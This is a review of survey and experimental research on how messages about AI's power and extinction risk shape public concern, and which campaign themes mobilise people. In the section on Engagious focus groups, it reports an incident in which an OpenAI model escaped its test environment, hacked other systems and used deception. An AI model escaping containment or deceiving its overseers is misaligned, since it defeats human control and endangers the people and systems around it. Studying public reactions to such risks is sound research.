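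None of the outcomes in the table measures concern about AI safety. The question about daily life covered jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, and people could become more pessimistic about all five without considering whether humans might lose control of AI.

Evidence that AI is already displacing workers can also have a large effect. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each manager watched a video of about two minutes, which summarised research on either how AI raises productivity or how it displaces workers, or, in the control group, gave neutral facts about AI companies.

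At the outset, over 70% of the managers felt positive about AI, about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. Among those shown the video on displacement, the intention to adopt AI or argue for it at work was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than in the control group. About two in three of them scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. They also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not choosing workers over machines. They seem to have become more cautious about changing anything.

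The productivity video also described AI as a powerful technology, but it had no significant effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out an average effect above 0.2 standard deviations. It mainly persuaded managers who were less familiar with AI, which suggests that the others had already heard about AI's benefits.

Menon and Zhang could have detected an effect less than half as large as the one on managers' plans to adopt AI, so low sensitivity can't fully explain their weaker results. The managers saw evidence about the present, which takes less trust to accept than a forecast, and answered questions about decisions they make themselves. People may say they will be more careful with a tool at work long before they become anxious about their own future.

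The managers' reasons also fit the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. In Merritt and colleagues' analysis, the fall in enthusiasm came equally from seeing more risk in AI and seeing less benefit. Yet research on displacement gives no reason to think AI is less productive. If anything, being able to replace a worker makes it more useful. This pattern would be a problem for anyone who hopes to worry people about AI by impressing them with it, because worry may itself make AI seem less impressive.

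Letting people use AI has a different effect from describing it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults direct experience of generative AI. These participants did not feel more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. The usual theory, that people demand protection because they feel threatened, does not explain this result. The experiment is a useful check on predictions that people will become afraid once they see AI for themselves, although using a chatbot in 2024 is very different from watching AI do most office work.

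### The missing experiment

A researcher could test the claim directly by giving people texts that differ only in how much AI is expected to change society, then asking how concerned they are about AI safety. No published experiment appears to have done this. Existing experiments either vary something else in the text or measure a different outcome.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it, including their concerns. American participants read several pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Half the texts described the systems in human terms. In one article, for example, people read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think"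 or that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants rated several statements, including one that humans may no longer be able to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI.

Describing AI as human-like made little or no difference. The combined results suggested that the two kinds of text had similar effects on fear of losing control, although the result for language models alone was inconclusive. Human-likeness is only part of what makes AI seem powerful. A text could describe a system that thinks and decides but changes little in the world, or one that transforms the economy without seeming human.

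Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and the power of nuclear weapons. After reading them, people saw AI's effect on society as more negative and were less confident in safety testing. But the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive. The study had too few readers to detect anything but a fairly large change, and it used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes any change harder to interpret. The articles also described power and danger together, so even if fear had clearly risen, it would be impossible to tell which of the two caused it.

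The same difficulty affects less formal tests. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the analogy, a child inherits a company and must hire adults to run it without being able to tell which of them are honest. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a measured difference in concern between readers and a control group. The analogy is also about whom to trust, not just how capable AI will be.

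*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people's average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% before the Harvard book talk to 56.9% after it. They also agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. So even people who were already very worried could become more so, but again the audience heard about the danger as well as the technology. Experiments with written extinction warnings, including the research in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, also concern which dangers people take seriously.

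Priming in the strict sense has been studied even less. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to put the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions for half of 1,500 participants. The phrase contains no forecast or argument. The planned outcomes are beliefs about the economy and support for redistribution, taxes on capital and AI regulation. Only support for AI regulation is close to safety, and people can want AI regulated for many other reasons.

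The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. One group could read that AI will matter about as much as the smartphone did, and another that it will matter as much as the industrial revolution did. Both texts would give the same date, cite the same experts and mention no dangers. Both groups would then say how worried they are that AI will escape human control, and how believable they found the text. Reliably detecting a difference of 4 points would require about 2,500 people per group. That is large for a survey experiment but feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI, automation and politics.

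## Do warnings of extinction raise concern, and do they crowd out other worries?

Reading that AI could wipe out humanity makes people find that danger somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't consistently make them take bias, misinformation or job loss less seriously. The best evidence comes from three experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran in 2024. It is harder to tell whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms in newspapers, legislatures and research, though it has made up only a small share of news coverage of AI's harms.

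### The distraction objection

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Critics replied that such warnings crowd out concern about other harms. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that the warnings distract the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today".

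Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in more detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that warnings of extinction can crowd out other worries. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to focus on a few subjects at a time. If extinction is one of them, less attention is left for AI's effects on workers and privacy, and for problems outside AI such as climate change. Measures to reduce the risk of extinction may also make other problems worse. Limits on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could make the technology less transparent and help a few firms to monopolise it.

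This argument depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. Richards and colleagues compare that outcome to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so improbable that societies sensibly spend little to prevent it. Someone who thought extinction from AI was fairly likely could accept all their points about limited attention and still conclude that the other problems should wait. So evidence that warnings of extinction crowd out other worries would not settle which danger deserves priority.

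A 2023 editorial in Nature also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, and that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Neither objection depends on people worrying less about bias.

### A limited pool of worry

The objection is based on an idea from psychology called the "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber developed in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If people can only worry so much, a new threat should make them worry less about the old ones. Early studies seemed to support this, finding that people expressed more doubt about climate change after the 2008 recession.

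COVID-19 was a much harder test of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, and the evidence mostly went against it. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, they thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for their own families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

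Attention therefore seems to be scarcer than worry. Worry can even spread from one threat to another, which psychologists call affect generalization. Sisco and colleagues found that worries about the pandemic and the climate tended to rise together. This spread seems even more likely between two dangers of the same technology, since someone who comes to distrust AI for one reason may be quicker to distrust it for others.

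But a long loss of attention could reduce worry too. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments in which people found an environmental risk more frightening after briefly focusing on it. If newspapers ignored algorithmic bias for ten years, readers might well stop worrying about it, and a survey conducted three months into a pandemic can't rule that out.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. The samples, balanced by gender and ideology, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

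One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the May experiment, they instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the June experiment, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with those who read nothing.

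| Belief | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

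An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance).

The extinction headlines raised belief that AI can cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This effect is modest, but participants read only five headlines. The effect was less certain on the ten-point scale, where it was not statistically significant after the correction.

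Crowding out would appear in the table as negative numbers in the last four rows. Only one of the seven results there is negative, and the clearest one, from February, is positive. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence that the warnings distract people from other worries. People who had just read about extinction still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

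The June experiment was also fairly precise. For the impact of immediate harms, the estimate of +0.11 came with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. The true effect therefore probably lies between

0.11 − 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.18 and 0.11 + 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ +0.40.

The same calculation also rules out falls of more than about 0.2 points on the other two ten-point questions about immediate harms asked in June. If extinction headlines distract individual readers from these harms, the effect is very small.

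The May result, a fall of 0.42 points, is larger than any fall consistent with the June figures, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). It may be due to chance or to differences between the studies. Half of the May sample was British, and each May participant rated only one statement about immediate risks, whereas everyone in June rated all of them. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.16 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

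A more basic limitation is that none of these questions measured how worried people were. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that the February question on capability mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they separated the two in May. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people believe in the dangers than about how concerned they are about safety.

### Attention outside the experiment

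*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the objection, that individuals who hear about one danger care less about another. But it adds that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The design of the experiments almost guarantees this. After reading about extinction, every participant rated at least one statement about immediate harms, so the questionnaire itself reminded participants of those harms. People who read about extinction in a newspaper get no such reminder. If the COVID-19 studies are right that attention is more limited than worry, the experiments tested the less likely kind of crowding out, in which one worry reduces another.

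Extinction appears to have taken up a small part of press coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that mentioned some harm from AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the 2023 extinction statement. About half (50.6%) covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal problems and violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The exact shares may be off, because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had identified, but the gap between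 existential risks and the two larger categories is very large.

Opinion pages in Sweden show something similar. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading newspapers up to October 2023. Short-term risks were central to 31 articles, and long-term or existential risks to 11. Articles about both became more common after ChatGPT came out, but those about short-term risks increased more. Politicians wrote 14 of the articles, none of which had a long-term risk as its main point. The warnings about long-term risks came mostly from a few academics, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles.

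A small share doesn't prove that nothing was crowded out, since immediate harms might have received even more coverage if nobody had mentioned extinction. A fall in that coverage wouldn't prove crowding out either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the distraction objection needs evidence that the supposed effect occurred, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it drew attention away from present harms. For example, critics blame extinction talk for hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper allows that a warning could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms.

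Governments' actions in late 2023 are mixed evidence on whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered harms to society such as bias and threats to democracy. The organisers said other international and domestic bodies were better placed to handle those harms.

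*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds a kind of distraction in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, though warnings of extinction did not cause it. Industry witnesses repeatedly described the spread of AI as unstoppable, which, according to the analysis, led senators to ignore problems that would otherwise have demanded difficult legislation. The paper infers this effect from transcripts and does not measure it. Still, describing AI as transformative might not build support for safety rules, because an audience that comes to see the technology as inevitable may decide that rules are pointless.

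Research on AI safety has grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics, which study harms such as discrimination. But the number of ethics papers may have grown even if their share fell, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

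Silva mainly complains that the growing field ignores present harms. Only 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, against 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because the model had to give each paper a single label and only the definition of ethics included discrimination. But the two fields do seem to be separate communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that about 83% of the links between researchers stayed within one field. If few people move between the fields, safety is more likely to compete with ethics for money and influence than for researchers.

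There is little evidence on whether warnings of extinction draw money away from other concerns about AI. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on democracy, rights and workers, so the warnings had evidently not stopped them from funding it. Nobody knows how much they would have promised without the warnings.

### An evening at Harvard

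A much longer warning had a larger effect, although on a very unusual audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

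Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges, and the researchers used each range's midpoint. The middle answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, while the average rose by only about 6 points. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

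The people who knew least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

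None of the self-described experts moved up, and two (20%) moved down, too few to show that the event reassured experts. People who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, whichever side they are on.

The attendees were not typical members of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a similar 2023 survey. Of the 89, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. Newcomers curious enough to attend may be much easier to persuade than those who would never have considered going.

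Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Forty answered beforehand but not afterwards, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. If none of the forty had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would have been

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points.

There was also no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments, from spending an hour thinking about the question, or from wanting to agree with the speaker, though anonymous answers should have limited that last effect. Participants reported their familiarity with the subject only after the event, when those who had just learned a lot may have underestimated what they knew before. That would exaggerate the link between being new to the subject and changing one's mind. There was no later survey to show whether the new estimates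 lasted.

The Harvard survey did not ask about bias, jobs or any other harm, so it can't show whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries. If people new to these warnings really are the easiest to persuade, the warnings should have less effect as more people hear them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read their headlines in 2024, more than two years before extinction became a mainstream political subject in September 2026, as described in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same five headlines might change fewer minds today, because many more readers would already have seen similar ones.

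## Which messages move people most?

When researchers ask people which warnings about AI would make them act, warnings about jobs and children do well and warnings about extinction come last. Anger at AI companies also looks like a strong theme, but nobody appears to have published a test that compares it directly with extinction. The tests below compare how a sample of the public reacts to different campaign messages. All of them took place before the September 2026 warnings, and several come from organisations that want to mobilise people or win elections.

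### Eighteen messages on six themes

The most detailed comparison comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for rules on AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent did this 15 times and so saw each message about three times.

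This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is the share of showings in which people picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. A message that 35% pick as best and 15% as worst scores

0.35 − 0.15 = +0.20.

Because people have to choose, they can't rate everything highly, as they often do on ordinary scales. But the scores are only relative. People pick one best and one worst message in each question, so the scores balance around zero, and some theme must come last even if all six would move people to act.

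| Theme | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strongest among people over 65 |
| Children | Also high | The three messages scored most alike; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Picked more often as worst | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Picked more often as worst | Strongest among people aged 35 to 44 |
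| Existential risk | Lowest average | Worst or second worst in most groups, fourth among people aged 18 to 24 |

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can greatly lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so poorly that it pulled the average below zero, though the other two messages averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but three sentences about extinction are a small sample of what a campaign could say about it.

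The themes drew on an earlier Seismic survey, which polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Of those surveyed, 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Yet people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the public sees AI as part of a system that already works against them.

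They used the same survey to look for people who would be easy to mobilise. Respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposed statements on 15 sliders, and a statistical model sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. The paper recommends two of these groups to campaigners:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI a lot and protest more than average. They are twice as likely as others to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
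- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, are somewhat older, richer and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI. They don't feel that their own jobs are especially at risk, but they are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

The researchers chose these groups partly because their members already take part in politics, which helps explain why they look easy to mobilise. The message test gives results by age, sex and vote but not for these two groups, so it doesn't show which messages would work on them.

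Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that years of extinction warnings have not made the public more worried. In the polls they cite, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI stayed at about 60%. Few people searched online for "AI extinction", while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says Seismic found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, which is hard to reconcile with the steady 60% in Seismic's own paper. Seismic's paper dates from November 2025, ten months before the September 2026 warnings. By the middle of that month, most Americans were at least willing to tell pollsters they feared extinction, according to the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*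 (2026).

### Three explanations for the failure of extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction should fail. They acknowledge that they infer all three from research on other subjects, because nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of death by pushing the thought away or by holding more tightly to what they already believe. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but lose it almost at once.

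The paper's own results fit this explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they did better than messages about extinction, and the AI stories that drew the most searches were about teenagers who had killed themselves. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made the danger seem more plausible to readers, who did not push the thought away. At the Harvard talk described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, no newcomer lowered their estimate of the risk. But avoidance could still stop people from clicking on an article or going to a talk in the first place. Experiments that show people the text would not detect this.

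The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI's abilities double every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, they will be 1,024 times as great. Someone who assumes that every six months will add only as much as the first six did will expect them to be 11 times as great. To that person, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, will seem far-fetched.

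This bias may well explain why detailed forecasts fail to convince people, but people don't need to extrapolate to understand a one-sentence warning that AI could end humanity. If the bias were the main obstacle, telling people the date should help, because they would not have to work it out themselves. But in Menon and Zhang's experiment, early dates did not worry people more than late ones. Many Americans surveyed in 2023 also already expected superintelligence soon, so they did not need persuading that AI would advance quickly.

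The third explanation is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with changing opinion and policy. They argue that viewers could relate to the film because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

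There is some evidence that people need something concrete to picture, though it doesn't have to be about them. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those that gave statistics, even though the victim was a stranger. In the Seismic test, messages about children were the second choice of people who had none, and World Guardians worry about AI despite feeling personally secure.

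### A real incident changes the argument

The best evidence that concrete events matter comes from two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026, reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious, a research firm, ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, looking for an argument for safety rules that would work with all four.

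In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

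Participants also began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*. In these groups, the comparison seems to have helped people understand a real event, though Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that such films would make an AI takeover seem silly. The August script had also included an admission that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood.

That is one of several reasons to be cautious about the result. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. The groups were not a representative sample, and Engagious gives no figures for the size of the change. Still, the difference between July and August is what one would expect from the COVID analogy.

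Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising future catastrophes. Participants supported the specific rules proposed, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who only want public support for such rules may therefore not need to mention extinction.

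The opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, did badly because people didn't believe it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who didn't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable either. Calming people by promising abundance may therefore be harder than the inverse relation between risk and benefit suggests.

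### What people worry about and what they would act on

Rankings change when people rate how worried they are instead of choosing what would make them act. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports a study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The website Clearer Thinking ran the study in October 2025, the same month as the Seismic test. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Jobs came fourth, concentration of power fifth, gradually handing control to AI seventh, inequality eleventh and superintelligence thirteenth. AI's own suffering came last and was the only concern with an average rating below 2 (somewhat concerned).

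The top three concerns were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, but many of the gaps further down could be due to chance. Superintelligence ranked low, but people were still fairly worried about it. People who worried about one item also tended to worry about the others (average correlation 0.48), which is further evidence that different fears about AI reinforce each other more than they compete.

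The study also suggests that people don't care mainly about what affects them personally. Of the participants, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Floods of low-quality AI content, which almost everyone online has seen, ranked fourteenth, below superintelligence.

Half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, for instance, the-second group were asked to imagine a billion cooperating AIs, each smarter than any human, and warned that losing control of them could end all life on Earth. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which could be chance. With about 200 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.28 standard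 deviations, so a small effect remains possible. But the longer descriptions evidently had much less effect than the Hugging Face incident seems to have had in Engagious' groups.

In a British trial from March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. These scores are not the percentages of people who would act. Participants who read about the use of AI in war became more worried about extinction than those who read about extinction itself, perhaps because the war text showed how a catastrophe might happen. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised results that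 AI safety campaigners could use immediately. A group with that aim seems unlikely to look for bad news about extinction messages, which makes the result a little more credible.

| Study | What people judged | Jobs | Children or relationships | Company power or inequality | Extinction or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | What would make them act | Highest of 6 | Children also high | Inequality below average | Lowest of 6 |
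| Travis M. | How concerned they were | 4th of 16 | Relationships 15th | Concentration of power 5th, inequality 11th | Superintelligence 13th |
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act after reading | 58 out of 100 | Relationships 38 | – | 14 |

Messages about extinction did poorly in all three studies, which used different methods in two countries. Results for messages about jobs were less consistent. They ranked first in the Seismic test, but that test had no environmental theme, and in Britain messages about the environment did much better than those about jobs. Messages about relationships did much worse than messages about children, so people probably respond to the children theme more because they want to protect a child than because AI companions in general make them uneasy.

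### How strong is the company-power frame?

The company-power frame presents AI as a way for a few firms to gain wealth and control at the expense of workers and citizens. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) uses a version of this frame when it lists the growing power of monopolistic, politically influential technology companies among the dangers to democracy.

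The Seismic test had no theme about concentration of power. The closest theme, inequality, did badly, but saying that the gains from AI go to the rich is different from accusing particular companies of taking control. The Clearer Thinking study suggests that people respond to the two differently. Inequality ranked lower than concentration of power and worried conservatives less than progressives (a correlation of −0.22), while concern about concentrated power had no notable link to political views.

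*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) draws on five focus groups and a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults in Britain. Of those surveyed, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% thought it would mainly benefit working people and the middle class. When asked who would gain, one focus group participant replied, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Stone found that presenting regulation as a way to rein in billionaires' power over technology was the only frame tested that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist party Reform UK. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred it to a pro-business alternative. That comparison doesn't show that the frame would beat a warning about children or extinction.

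Stone also ran dial tests of five policy messages. The highest-scoring messages named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done. People initially liked hopeful messages without a culprit or a plan, but liked them much less on reflection. This may partly explain the company-power frame's appeal, since it always includes someone to hold responsible.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) is the largest test of the frame. The firm combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026, measuring how much each raised support for the Democratic Party. Videos it calls "AI-specific populism" raised support more than videos on other topics. The sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that "mega-corporations" plan to keep all the profits. It then promises a guaranteed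 job, free health care and protection from losing one's home, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document because its final result concerns which rhetoric wins votes for Democrats. That is a fair description of the video tests, and a good reason not to treat them as measures of concern about AI. A viewer could support Democrats more because the script promises free health care. The script also combines several messages, so the result can't show how much of the effect comes from anger at companies, fear for jobs or generous promises.

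Still, the script is relevant to whether belief in transformative AI helps a campaign. It opens with a claim about how powerful AI will become, then immediately turns to who will control that power and who will lose out. If the script works for the reasons Blue Rose thinks it does, people may respond most strongly to AI's power when they hear about who will use it against them.

The frame may also appeal to voters who aren't Democrats. In Blue Rose's polling, 50% of Trump voters wanted the government to prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over giving incentives to technology companies, even if that limited the companies' profits, while 24% preferred the incentives. But only 41% of Trump voters agreed that America is rigged for the elite, compared with 88% of Kamala Harris voters. A message that attacks AI companies may therefore appeal to more Trump voters than one that attacks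 the whole economic system.

### Why a persuasive message may not mobilise anyone

One message can persuade more people than another, by changing what they believe, yet mobilise fewer of them to act. Suppose a warning of extinction convinces 100 of 1,000 readers, and 2% of those 100 write to a politician, producing two letters. A message about jobs convinces hardly anyone, because 700 of the 1,000 readers were already worried, but it prompts 1% of those 700 to write, producing seven letters. This difference explains how Hoes and Gilardi could find that extinction headlines change beliefs while Seismic found that extinction messages are the least likely to make people act.

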